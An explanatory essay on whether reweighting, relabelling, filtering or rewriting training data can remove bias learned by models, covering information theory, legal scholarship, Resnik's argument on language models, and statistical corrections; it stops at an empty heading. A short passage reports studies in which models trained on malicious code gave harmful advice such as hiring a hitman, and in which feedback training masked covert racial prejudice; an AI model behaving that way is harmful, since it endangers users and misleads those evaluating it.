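# Garbage in, garbage out: can restructuring data remove the bias a model learns from it?

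## What the saying claims and what can be wrong with data

"Garbage in, garbage out" is a saying from the early years of computing that means flawed input produces flawed output, however the machine processes it. People now apply it mostly to machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from past examples. There it suggests that if the examples are biased, the system will learn the same bias, and rearranging the examples beforehand will not help. Researchers disagree about whether that is true, partly because "bias" covers several different faults and partly because they mean different things by removing one.

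The idea is older than the phrase. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines, recalled in his 1864 memoir that two members of Parliament, one from each House, had asked him whether the right answers would come out if wrong figures went in. He could not grasp "the kind of confusion of ideas that could provoke such a question". In a passage that is rarely quoted, he added that he could build his Analytical Engine so that, once it had received a question, someone could stop it, turn every movable figure-wheel to some other digit and restart it, and the next calculation would still be correct. He thought this property useless, since the mechanism should be kept locked under glass. He did not describe how it would work, but presumably the engine would have had to keep the correct figures somewhere the tampering did not reach.

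The phrase was in print by 10 November 1957, in an Indiana newspaper article about army mathematicians that Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reproduces. In the article, Specialist William D. Mellin applied it to bad programming rather than bad data, explaining that a "sloppily programmed" problem gives an incorrect answer because the machine cannot think for itself. By October 1961, a Virginia newspaper was using the phrase in its modern sense, about the information that staff fed into a naval supply computer. Two months later, a reader of the *Los Angeles Times* complained that data-processing people had coined "gigo" to defend their position, and argued that a proper system should include controls that secure proper results.

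Many accounts credit the phrase to George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* traces that credit to an anonymous 2007 Wikipedia edit. A footnote added in 2011 cites a book published after the edit. In a 2004 blog comment, Fuechsel wrote that he had always believed he coined the phrase while teaching a course in 1958 or 1959, but then asked, "Did I?" The Indiana article predates the course, and Mellin did not claim to have coined the phrase.

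### A weak claim and a strong one

The saying combines two claims. The weak one is that bad data tend to give bad results, and the strong one is that nothing done to the data between collection and training can prevent this.

Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for a science of how training shapes models, cites an extensive literature on biases that pass from data into models, including gender stereotypes about occupations and face-recognition systems with very different error rates across demographic groups. In a guide for people who build such models, Google says that low-quality data will make the end product low-quality, however striking it is, which is almost the strongest possible version of the saying. The guide then recommends correcting spellings, fixing units and filling in missing values, which would be pointless if the strong claim held for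 every kind of garbage.

The strong claim rests on a mathematical argument that processing cannot add information the input lacks, but because the claim is universal, a single exception would refute it. *Understanding Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) concluded that a model does not automatically pick up every bias in its training data. This shows that a model may happen to ignore a bias, but not that someone can remove one deliberately. *Position* describes deliberate removal in practice as trial and error. Practitioners measure bias after training and then try resampling or reweighting, but they have no theory for predicting which change to the data would produce the model they want.

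In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane criticises a related slogan, "bias in, bias out", for blaming only the data. Even with clean data, for instance, a training procedure that counts all errors equally may reduce errors for a large group at the expense of a small one.

### Training data, labels and models

In the most common kind of machine learning, the training data are examples, each like a row in a spreadsheet. Google's *Supervised Learning* illustrates this with weather data. The features are the values used to make a prediction, such as temperature, humidity and air pressure. The label is the recorded answer, here the amount of rain that fell. A model is a large set of numbers used to calculate a predicted label from the features.

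Training adjusts those numbers. If the model predicts 1.15 inches of rain for a day and the recorded amount is 0.75, training shifts the numbers so that its next prediction for that day is closer to 0.75. This is repeated over all the examples, often several times. Developers then evaluate the model by comparing its predictions with the labels on examples they held back from training.

Training fits the model to the recorded labels, and evaluation scores it against more recorded labels, so neither step compares its predictions with the rain that actually fell. If the gauge reads low every Tuesday, a model that predicts too little rain on Tuesdays will get an excellent score.

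### Five faults

Bias means a systematic departure of data or outputs from a stated standard. That standard may be the truth or a norm of fair treatment, and a dataset can meet one without meeting the other.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses a story to show why the kind of fault in the data matters. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on people's ratings of past candidates, and it rarely picks women. He also gathers data on many more women, but nothing changes. More data helped the smile detector because it had been trained on too few pictures of women. The hiring model already had plenty of examples, but the ratings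 themselves were the problem, and the new ratings came from the same source and had the same fault.

A dataset can contain too few examples of a group. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that researchers long used to train image classifiers, took about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the picture came from Pakistan or India. Representative sampling does not necessarily fix this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population also makes up 5% of a representative sample, which may still be too few examples.

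Label bias means that labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) gives the example of a language model that extracts disease labels from radiologists' reports and may do so less accurately when the reports are in another language. Patients at some hospitals then get worse labels than patients at others. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that models tolerate random label noise but are sensitive to even modest label bias. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, whereas a model learns errors that lean one way within a group as if they were facts about that group.

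Labels can be accurate but record something other than what the model is meant to predict. A court that wants to predict crime cannot observe crime, so its model learns from arrests. Even if every arrest is recorded correctly, arrests depend on policing as well as on offending, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains, and if the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, the gap between arrests and crimes will be wider there. Some critics would therefore use only arrests for violent crime, which they think policing distorts less.

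Selection bias arises when the quantity being studied affects who or what enters the data. The standard example is the mathematician Abraham Wald's advice on warplanes. The US military wanted to armour the places where returning planes had the most bullet holes. Wald's group recommended armouring the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. A model trained only on diagrams of the returning planes would have given the military's answer. Wald's group had outside information, meaning knowledge of how the data were distorted that the data did not contain.

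The last fault occurs when data accurately record unequal treatment. The average Black American has less wealth and a lower income than the average white American, and a lender's model that never receives an applicant's race may still give Black applicants lower scores on average. The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that if past discrimination produced the gap in wealth, a bank that acts on the scores compounds the earlier injustice. Such data may be very biased relative to a norm of fair treatment, even though they have no bias relative to the truth.

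These faults overlap. Arrest records measure the wrong thing, and if the police treat two groups differently, they are also biased labels for crime. The faults also differ in how much harm they do, and the one that gets the most attention may not be the worst. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged seven datasets, five of personal records in tables and two of medical images. They deleted some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or switched a share of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and they varied how strongly the remaining features indicated group membership. Then they scored the resulting models on unaltered test data. Missing examples led to less discrimination than the literature had supposed, while biased labels combined with features that revealed the group were far more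 damaging. However, the experiment has to treat the original test labels as correct, and one of the seven datasets records reoffending, where those labels may already be biased.

### Ways of restructuring data

Restructuring covers any change to the training data or to how a model encodes them:

- Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others without altering them.
- Relabelling changes recorded answers that someone believes to be wrong or unfair.
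- Removing features deletes a column such as sex, and sometimes also its proxies, which are features that carry information about it, as a postcode can indicate ethnicity.
- Changing representations alters the lists of numbers by which a model encodes its inputs; concept erasure does this so that a chosen attribute can no longer be predicted from them.
- Filtering drops whole examples, for instance web pages that contain words on a blocklist.
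- Rewriting keeps an example but changes its wording.

Collecting new data differs from restructuring because it adds information that the old data lacked. The engineer with the smile detector, for example, did not restructure anything. Relabelling is harder to classify. A doctor who re-reads the scans and corrects the labels adds outside information, while a program that evens out the labels by formula adds only its author's assumptions.

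### What counts as removal

Suppose an employer has records on 1,000 past applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. All of them took a test, and 250 in each group passed. In the records, all 250 applicants who passed in group A are marked as suitable for the job, but only 150 of the 250 who passed in group B are. Nobody who failed is marked as suitable.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
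| Passed, recorded as suitable | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Passed, recorded as unsuitable | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Failed, recorded as suitable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed, recorded as unsuitable | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| All applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The employer wants to remove any bias from these records before training a model on them. There are at least three ways to judge whether the removal has worked.

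One is equal outcomes. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B)$$

where $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the model predicts "suitable". The records themselves fall short of this, with 50% of A marked suitable and 30% of B. A model that accepted everyone who passed would satisfy it, at 50% in each group.

Another is that nobody can recover the group from the remaining data. With the group column removed, guessing A for every applicant marked suitable and B for everyone else is right for 250 + 350 = 600 of the 1,000, compared with the 500 expected from coin flips. Guessing the same way from the test result is right for exactly 500, so the test result alone carries no information about the group. With many features, guessing the group requires a separate model. Ceccon and colleagues train one to predict the group from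 all the other features and score it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The third is agreement with the truth: does the model pick the people who would in fact do the job well?

These can conflict. If a decision depends only on data from which nobody can recover the group, demographic parity follows, but parity does not guarantee that the group is unrecoverable. An employer can reach parity by filling a separate quota from each group, with the group written on every file. A coin toss for each applicant gives equal chances and reveals nothing about the group, but it is useless for finding good workers. If two groups differ in the outcome being predicted, a perfectly accurate model will violate parity and reveal information about the group. Suresh and Guttag note that predictions independent of the group might make sense in hiring but not in medicine, where sex and race can matter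 to understanding a patient's symptoms.

Even agreement with the truth can be measured in conflicting ways when a model makes mistakes. The best-known case emerged in 2016 and involved COMPAS, a program that many US courts use to score the risk of reoffending. Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, so by that measure the scores were equally accurate for both groups. But among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely to have received a high-risk score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer scientists then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect predictor can equalise both measures across the groups, except in highly unusual circumstances.

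The table of 1,000 applicants has no column for who would have done the job well. In B, 100 people passed the test but are recorded as unsuitable. They may be good workers with inaccurate records, or the test may have overstated their ability, and the counts would be the same in either case.

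## The view that processing cannot remove bias

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, supports the view that rearranging biased data is futile. It states that no calculation on data can increase the information the data contain about anything else. Legal scholars have reached a similar conclusion from how prediction works, and the linguist Philip Resnik has reached one from how developers train language models.

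### The data-processing inequality

Let $Y$ be the truth that someone wants to know and $D$ the data they have. The mutual information between the two measures how much uncertainty about $Y$ disappears, on average, when someone learns $D$:

$$I(Y;D)=\sum_{y,d}p(y,d)\,\log_2\frac{p(y,d)}{p(y)\,p(d)}$$

Here $p(y,d)$ is the probability that the truth is $y$ and the data are $d$, and $p(y)\,p(d)$ is what it would be if the two were unrelated. Mutual information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If $Y$ is the result of a fair coin toss and $D$ reveals it, $I(Y;D)$ is 1 bit. If $D$ has nothing to do with the toss, every fraction in the formula equals 1, so every logarithm is 0 and $I(Y;D)$ is 0, the lowest value it can take.

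Now let $T(D)$ be anything computed from $D$ alone, such as a reweighted dataset, a table with a column missing, or a trained model. The theorem is:

$$I(Y;T(D))\le I(Y;D)$$

To prove it, write $T$ for $T(D)$ and add up the information that $D$ and $T$ jointly carry about $Y$, starting once with $D$ and once with $T$:

$$I(Y;D)+I(Y;T\mid D)=I(Y;T)+I(Y;D\mid T)$$

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Someone who knows $D$ can work out $T$, so they learn nothing more about $Y$ from $T$, and $I(Y;T\mid D)=0$. The last term cannot be negative, so $I(Y;T)$ cannot exceed $I(Y;D)$. Random steps such as shuffling do not change this limit, provided the randomness is unrelated to $Y$.

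In the earlier example of the employer with 1,000 applicants, 100 people in group B passed the test but have "unsuitable" on file. Suppose that either all 100 would have done the job well or none would, and that the employer thinks these equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The counts in the table are the same either way, so the table provides 0 bits about which is true. By the inequality, so does every reweighted, relabelled or trimmed version of the table and every model trained on any of them. The employer can still relabel all 100 as suitable, but that is a guess that the table cannot confirm or refute.

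### What the theorem leaves open

Data can be biased without having lost any information. Suppose the rain gauge that reads low on Tuesdays shows exactly half the true amount on those days. Doubling the Tuesday readings corrects them. The corrected readings carry the same information about the rain as the originals, so the correction is consistent with the theorem. If someone had instead left the gauge indoors on Tuesdays, it would have read zero in any weather, and no arithmetic on those zeros would recover the amount of rain.

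The doubling requires someone to know about the factor of two. Mutual information depends on $p(y,d)$, which describes how records relate to the truth, and a person who has only the records does not know $p(y,d)$. Data can therefore contain a lot of information about the truth and still mislead everyone who takes them at face value.

The theorem does not rule out using outside information of this kind. If $W$ is what the employer learns elsewhere, the most information the restructured data can carry about $Y$ rises from $I(Y;D)$ to $I(Y;D,W)$. In the all-or-none case, one reliable reference for one of the 100 rejected applicants would supply the missing bit.

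Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, told Communications of the ACM that models are in some ways "just a mirror of the data", so people who want better models need to intervene on the data. But he called curing bias with synthetic data a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who already had a correct model of the world to generate the data from would not need machine learning. An example from Olga Russakovsky of Princeton, in the same article, suggests that much less knowledge can be enough. If sunglasses and hats usually appear together in the training pictures, a system may fail to tell them apart, and designers can add artificial pictures of faces with only one of the two. To do this, they need to know only that hats and sunglasses are separate things.

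The inequality also holds for information about the group, $G$, rather than the truth: $I(G;T(D))\le I(G;D)$. This supports the case for repairing data, because processing can never add information about the group and may well remove some. In the employer's table, the suitability mark carries about 0.03 bits of information about whether an applicant belongs to A or B, and the test result carries none. An employer who keeps only the test results therefore removes all the information about the group, and needs nothing beyond the data to do so.

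Finally, the theorem is about what the data contain, and a learner may not be able to extract all of it. Suppose a lender's model can only add up weighted columns, and the best predictor of default is the ratio of debt to income. The model cannot calculate that ratio, so adding a column for it improves the predictions, even though the column adds no information beyond the other two. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) generalizes this idea. Standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, so the paper defines "epiplexity", a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It excludes whatever looks random to such an observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator. The paper's estimates of epiplexity also helped identify changes to datasets that improved models' performance on data unlike their training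 data. Every real model has limited computing power, so restructured data can produce a better model than the original data. Restructuring still cannot help with the 100 rejected applicants, because there was nothing about them to extract.

### Prediction as a mirror

Barocas and Selbst (2016) made a legal version of the argument, without information theory, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a law review article on employment discrimination. They wrote that "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with". Barocas and Selbst (2015) had explained why to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*: "The computer necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". For example, if an employer has consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges, a program trained on those decisions may learn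 to reject them too. If managers have given disabled workers lower ratings than colleagues who performed equally well, the program cannot detect the bias from those ratings.

Barocas and Selbst wrote that bad data *allow* an algorithm to inherit prejudice, not that it always does. (Under some kinds of selection, a model can even be biased in the opposite direction from the people who produced its data.) They also described a different problem, in which the model is "too good". The company Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so distance may also indicate race, and Evolv stopped using it. The data were accurate about who quit, so the company gave up some predictive accuracy to follow a norm of fair treatment. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how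 strongly a useful feature must correlate with a group before someone should remove it.

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson (2019) made the argument more general in *Bias In, Bias Out*, a title adapted from "garbage in, garbage out". She examined the tools that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. She argued that prediction works like a mirror because it finds patterns in the past and projects them forward, so "a racially unequal past will necessarily produce racially unequal outputs". In her view, judges who rely on experience also reflect that past, but less clearly, so abandoning the algorithm leaves the inequality in place and makes it harder to see.

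The tools mostly predict arrests, but most crimes do not lead to an arrest. In 2017, US police forces that reported figures cleared 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences by arrest. Mayson calculated from federal figures that the arrest rate that year was at least twice as high for Black people as for white people in every category of crime except drink-driving, liquor-law violations and drunkenness. It was about seven times as high for murder and robbery.

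Much of her article distinguishes two possible causes of such a gap. Police may arrest one group more often for the same conduct, as with marijuana, which Black and white Americans use at about equal rates. Or the groups may commit a given crime at different rates, and where they do, she attributes the difference to segregation and poverty. She says distortion by the police can in theory be corrected, and that courts should stop using the data where it cannot. But a real difference in crime rates "cannot be eliminated within the risk-assessment system". A tool altered to ignore that difference would miss more of the crimes committed by the group with the higher rate. Since most crime occurs within racial groups, the victims of those crimes would disproportionately belong to that group too.

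So Mayson does not hold the strong claim for every kind of bias. She argues that correcting distorted records requires facts that people rarely have. Unless someone knows the true offending rates, adjusting the data to fit a preferred picture "merely distorts the predictive mirror". The employer with the 100 applicants has the same problem. For accurate records, she shows that making predictions equal reduces their accuracy, which matters only to someone who wants accuracy more than demographic parity. She proposes leaving the measurement alone and changing the response, by offering people at high risk support instead of detention. Cofone, another legal scholar, prefers to alter the training data.

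One of her examples even shows processing that reduces a distortion. As a public defender in New Orleans, she learned little from a Black man's three past arrests, because the police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things, whereas three arrests of a white man were a bad sign. A model without access to race has to treat the two men alike, so it overstates the Black man's risk relative to the white man's. A model with access to race could learn that arrests mean less for Black men than for white men. This works only if the outcome it learns to predict is less distorted than the arrests it uses as evidence. If the outcome is another arrest for something trivial, the model will learn to predict what the police do.

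### Resnik's argument about language models

Unlike court tools, which have a few dozen inputs and one label, a language model has no such label and learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that harmful bias follows from this design.

His starting point is what makes a language model good. Treat human language as a probability distribution $p$ over sequences of words, and the model as another distribution $q$. Developers train the model to minimise the cross-entropy between them:

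$$H(p,q)=-\sum_{w}p(w)\log q(w)$$

This is smallest when $q$ equals $p$, so a model scores best when it produces each sequence exactly as often as people do. A model that used a stereotype less often than people do would score worse.

To predict human writing well, a model almost has to capture some of the hidden structure that produced it. That structure includes grammar and everyday physics, but also racial stereotypes and misinformation, because, in Resnik's words, "a lot of what's in people's heads sucks".

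He then asks whether such a model could separate the good from the bad, and offers three statements, all of them statistically true in present-day America:

- Nurses work in healthcare.
- Nurses tend to dress in blue on the job.
- Nurses tend to wear dresses at formal events.

Nurses work in healthcare by definition. That they wear blue clothing is a contingent fact, true now but not by definition, and nobody minds if a person or a program uses it to guess who is a nurse. The link between nurses and dresses is also contingent, but it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics supported the guess. In text, "nurse" appears much more often near "hospital" than near "theatre" because of its meaning, and much more often near "she" than near "he" because of how society is arranged. Language models are trained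 to use both patterns in the same way, to predict words. Resnik concludes that the models "have no basis for distinguishing" definitions from contingent facts, or acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones.

The nurse examples are all true, so they are biased only when judged against a norm of fair treatment. In *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says* (2025), a University of Maryland interview, Resnik added associations that are also biased when judged against the truth. Text links certain groups with words such as "greedy" or "lazy", and a model learns the link from how often people write it, whether or not it has any basis.

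His paper also tries to define harmful bias exactly. Take the outputs a system gives, and compare them with those it would give if its encoding of the input left out whatever a norm forbids it to use, such as gender. The further apart the two sets of outputs, the more the system relies on forbidden information. (The accepted manuscript prints the reciprocal of that distance, which would make a system that ignored gender infinitely biased, so this is presumably a slip.)

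### Why he thinks human feedback does not fix it

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements. They have the model produce responses, ask people which ones they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model so that its responses score higher on the second model. Resnik gives several reasons to doubt that this removes bias.

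Developers choose and instruct the small number of people who make the judgements, so one poorly understood set of biases partly replaces another. Norms also change, sometimes faster than companies release models. He notes that Americans in the 1930s stigmatised wearing glasses.

A more technical reason is that the procedure penalises the model for moving too far from its original state. Without the penalty, the model may start producing gibberish that scores well. In the standard formulation, the ideal model gives each response its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Any response that the original model could give therefore remains possible. But if a response scores $10\beta$ below an alternative, its probability relative to that alternative falls by a factor of about 22,000. The penalty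 therefore makes complete removal impossible in theory, but allows a reduction so large that few users would notice the bias that remains. How large the reduction is in practice depends on whether the people giving feedback ever see the biased behaviour.

Resnik's best evidence that remaining bias may go unnoticed is a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. They reported that language models described African Americans in flattering terms, such as "intelligent" and "ambitious", when asked about them, yet still showed prejudice against text written in African American English. They concluded that feedback had hidden the models' racism on the surface without changing the deeper stereotypes. The models they tested are old now, but the result shows that a fix can pass the obvious test and fail a less obvious one. Resnik compares the process to squeezing a balloon, which moves the bulge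 somewhere else.

Resnik also cites a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write malicious code, after which the models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One model suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. Resnik reasonably takes this as a sign of how little anyone knows about what further training does. But the result fits less well with the idea that further training reaches only the surface, since a narrow set of examples changed the models' behaviour widely.

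### Does "inevitable" follow?

Resnik's paper ends with objections from colleagues and reviewers. Some thought he was stating the obvious, because no person or machine is free of a standpoint. He sympathises, and asks developers to set out their moral reasoning openly. Others asked whether the bias does any harm. He found it surprisingly hard to locate systematic studies of harm in real use, since most of the research tests models on hypothetical decisions. He replies that a drug can be delayed or abandoned because of worrying laboratory results alone. To the objection that people are biased too, he answers that societies have long experience of countering human bias, and that a model's bias comes from a design that people could change. He accepts that a redesigned model might be less useful for a time.

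A more damaging objection is that models may work out the missing distinctions from text. Resnik admits he has no proof that they don't, but he says it is up to his critics to show that they do. He rules out evidence that comes only from asking a model, since a model can describe a distinction without acting on it.

The objection seems stronger than Resnik's reply. People often write "male nurse" and almost never "healthcare nurse". Women doctors complain in print that patients take them for nurses, and other people write advice against assuming it. A model that predicts text well has to capture these patterns as well as the link between "nurse" and "she". In terms of the data-processing inequality, Resnik's argument requires human text to contain no information about which inferences people find acceptable, but it plainly contains a good deal. The training objective gives the model no reason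 to act on that information, because the model scores best by reproducing both the stereotype and the complaint as often as people do.

Asked what evidence would change his mind, Resnik says that tests alone should not be enough, and that confidence should also rest on understanding how a model works inside. That is a reasonable standard for calling a system safe, but a system's failure to meet it does not show that the bias remains.

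He assumes that a single model serves all users and purposes, that it learns from text alone, and that the text is a huge and largely unselected sample, "as opposed to selected materials that may give rise to less bias". His largest concession is that his conclusions about inevitability could change if these assumptions did. Filtering or rewriting the training text changes the last assumption, so his argument does not apply to a developer who restructures the text before training. Only experiments on text corpora can show how much restructuring achieves.

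Resnik does show that learning to predict human text will not, by itself, remove the biases in the text. To conclude that bias is inevitable, he would also have to assume that nobody can supply the missing distinctions before, during or after that training. He rejects this assumption. He says that systems that learn from human language need not perpetuate its biases, and suggests designing models that represent a word's stable meaning separately from what people happen to associate with it. He objects to a model's inability to sort its input, rather than to the input itself, as in "garbage in, garbage out".

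### One model for every purpose

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*. They examine the formal definitions of fairness that researchers developed for narrow uses such as lending, and ask whether a general-purpose large language model (LLM) could satisfy any of them.

The simplest definition of fairness requires that the model never receive the sensitive attribute. A bank can meet this requirement by deleting a column from its data, but text isn't organized into columns. Anthis and colleagues imagine a sentence saying that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing it with "a country" hides the implication that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. And models can often guess an author's age, location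 and gender from writing that mentions none of them.

A stricter definition requires representations from which nobody can recover the sensitive attribute, but different tasks need different attributes. Gender should not affect a loan, but someone who wants help with an email about sexism at work needs a model that can use information about gender. Removing every attribute that is sensitive in some task would leave a model with little use. Corrections can also cause errors outside the context they were meant for. In February 2024, an adjustment towards a norm of fair treatment led Google's Gemini to depict European and American historical figures inaccurately, as racially diverse when almost all of them had been white men.

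Two models that are each fair by some definition can also form an unfair system when one takes the other's output as its input.

The paper's claim is narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests. Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop their claims mathematically or measure how far a model could go towards satisfying existing definitions of fairness, and that new definitions might avoid the problems. They also think that a model which follows instructions might eventually apply the right standard in each context when told to. They argue against the possibility of a model that is fair for every group in every use at once. A hospital or an employer that wants to remove one known bias from one application has a much smaller task, and they recommend evaluating models in specific settings of that kind.

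## The view that biased data can be repaired

People who know how a dataset became distorted can often reverse the distortion, as doubling the Tuesday readings corrects the rain gauge's record. Medical statisticians do this routinely. Computer scientists have proved that, under certain conditions, a model trained on biased data can match the best model that accurate data would have produced.

### Weighting by the chance of being recorded

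Varoquaux (2024), in *When AIs must overcome the data*, describes how predicted hospital stays were consistently too short at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. This happened because the data covered only finished stays, and the epidemic was so new that only people with mild illness had gone home. Varoquaux calls this form of selection bias a classic problem in medical statistics, and the standard solution is to give more weight to the few people who had been ill for a long time.

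Suppose a hospital admits two patients a day for 20 days, one who will stay for 5 days and one who will stay for 15. At the end of day 20, 15 of the short stays have finished but only 5 of the long ones, so the finished stays average 7.5 days. The average for all 40 stays is 10 days. A short stay had a 75% chance of having finished by then, and a long one had a 25% chance. Dividing each count by its chance gives 15/0.75 = 20 short stays and 5/0.25 = 20 long ones, which brings the average to 10 days.

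In general, if case $i$ has a chance $\pi_i$ of entering the data, statisticians give it a weight of $1/\pi_i$. The corrected average of some quantity $x$ is:

$$\bar{x}=\frac{\sum_i x_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

where the sums run over the recorded cases. A case with a one-in-four chance of entering the data counts four times if it does enter and not at all if it doesn't, so on average it counts once.

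The hospital can work out these chances from its admission dates. But if some patients stay for 30 days, none of them can have left by day 20, and no weight can make up for cases that had no chance of entering the data. Statisticians therefore also use the unfinished stays, since a patient who has been in bed for 18 days will stay for at least 18. In an intensive care unit in Wuhan, 38 of 59 Covid patients had left two months after the first admission, and those 38 had stayed 13 days on average. A method that also counted the patients still in the unit gave an average of 23 days. Once all but one had left, the average was about 21 days.

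Weighting also works on a large scale. UK Biobank, a medical research database, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 to take part, and 5.5% did. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared the volunteers with census records of people of the same ages in the same areas. Only 4.4% of the volunteers reported poor health, against 9.3% in the census. Some relationships were reversed among the volunteers, with older volunteers slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health.

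The researchers used ten characteristics that both datasets recorded, such as education, employment and number of cars, to estimate each volunteer's chance of taking part. They then weighted each volunteer by the inverse of that chance. The weighted share in poor health rose to 8.5%. For relationships between yes-or-no characteristics, the weights removed 87% of the bias on average. That test is partly circular, because the weights came from the same characteristics. When the researchers calculated the weights without the two characteristics whose relationship they were testing, weighting still removed about 69% of the bias.

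The correction makes estimates less precise, because a few heavily weighted people stand in for many who stayed away. Van Alten and colleagues estimate that the database is only as informative as a representative sample 32% of its size. The weights also cannot correct for anything that affected volunteering but is unrelated to the ten characteristics.

### Wrong labels with known error rates

Wrong labels need a different correction, because the people concerned are already in the data. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to make it when someone knows the error rates. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label. For a given prediction, let $\ell_+$ be the loss if the person is truly suitable and $\ell_-$ the loss if they are not. Let $\rho_+$ be the chance that a suitable person has "unsuitable"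 on file, and $\rho_-$ the chance of the opposite error. The aim is to find replacement losses, $\tilde\ell_+$ and $\tilde\ell_-$, that training can apply to the recorded labels and that equal the true losses on average:

$$(1-\rho_+)\,\tilde\ell_+ +\rho_+\,\tilde\ell_-=\ell_+$$

$$(1-\rho_-)\,\tilde\ell_- +\rho_-\,\tilde\ell_+=\ell_-$$

Solving the two equations gives:

$$\tilde\ell_+=\frac{(1-\rho_-)\,\ell_+-\rho_+\,\ell_-}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}\qquad \tilde\ell_-=\frac{(1-\rho_+)\,\ell_--\rho_-\,\ell_+}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

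*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) later derived the same formula as one case of a general method for undoing known corruption of labels.

In the employer's records, 250 people in group B passed the test, of whom 150 have "suitable" on file and 100 have "unsuitable". Suppose the employer learns that managers wrongly rejected 40% of the suitable people in B and never accepted an unsuitable one. Then $\rho_+=0.4$ and $\rho_-=0$, and the total loss for the 250 is:

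$$150\times\frac{\ell_+-0.4\,\ell_-}{0.6}+100\,\ell_-=250\,\ell_+$$

This total is the same as if all 250 were recorded as "suitable". The 150 recorded cases count as 150/0.6 = 250, and the negative term cancels the 100 wrong labels.

The calculation still produces an answer when the assumed error rate is wrong. If managers rejected 20% of the suitable people rather than 40%, the true number of suitable people is 150/0.8, or about 188, and the correction for 40% overestimates it by about 62. Suppose the employer interviews anyone with at least an 80% chance of being suitable. The people in B who passed have a true chance of 75%, so under that rule they should not be interviewed. The uncorrected records put their chance at 60% and would have led to the right decision, but the corrected data put it at 100%, so the employer interviews them all.

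The errors must also be random among suitable people. Suppose the 100 people rejected in B were all suitable and all came from one college. The 40% error rate is still correct, and the total loss is still $250\,\ell_+$. But all the labels for that college's graduates are "unsuitable", so a model that uses college as an input learns to reject them. Natarajan and colleagues left the study of errors that depend on the individual to future work.

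Finally, the two error rates must add up to less than 1. At exactly 1, suitable and unsuitable people are equally likely to be recorded as "suitable", so the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. As the sum approaches 1, the correction magnifies chance variation, so it needs more data. With both rates at 40%, for example, $\tilde\ell_+$ is $3\ell_+-2\ell_-$.

The same paper's second method is to change the cut-off. A person in B with an even chance of being suitable has only a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of being recorded as suitable. The employer should therefore accept anyone whose predicted chance of being recorded as suitable is above 30%. Giving suitable records a weight of 0.7 in training and unsuitable ones 0.3 has the same effect.

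In the paper's most striking experimental result, a model was still 88.5% accurate with 40% of the labels flipped, compared with 90.8% when none were. But the flips were equally common in both directions, and in that case the second method is the same as an ordinary model with no correction. The result therefore shows how well models tolerate evenly spread errors. In a better test, the researchers made the errors uneven by flipping 30% of positive labels and 10% of negative ones. The corrected loss was the most accurate of five methods on four of six benchmark datasets and the least accurate on one. The researchers chose the error rates that worked best on held-back data with the same kind of errors, rather than giving the method the true rates. In another experiment they misstated the rates by up to 40 percentage points, and accuracy mostly stayed close to what the true rates gave, although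 a mistake that large would make a count of positive cases badly wrong.

### Recovering the best model without the error rates

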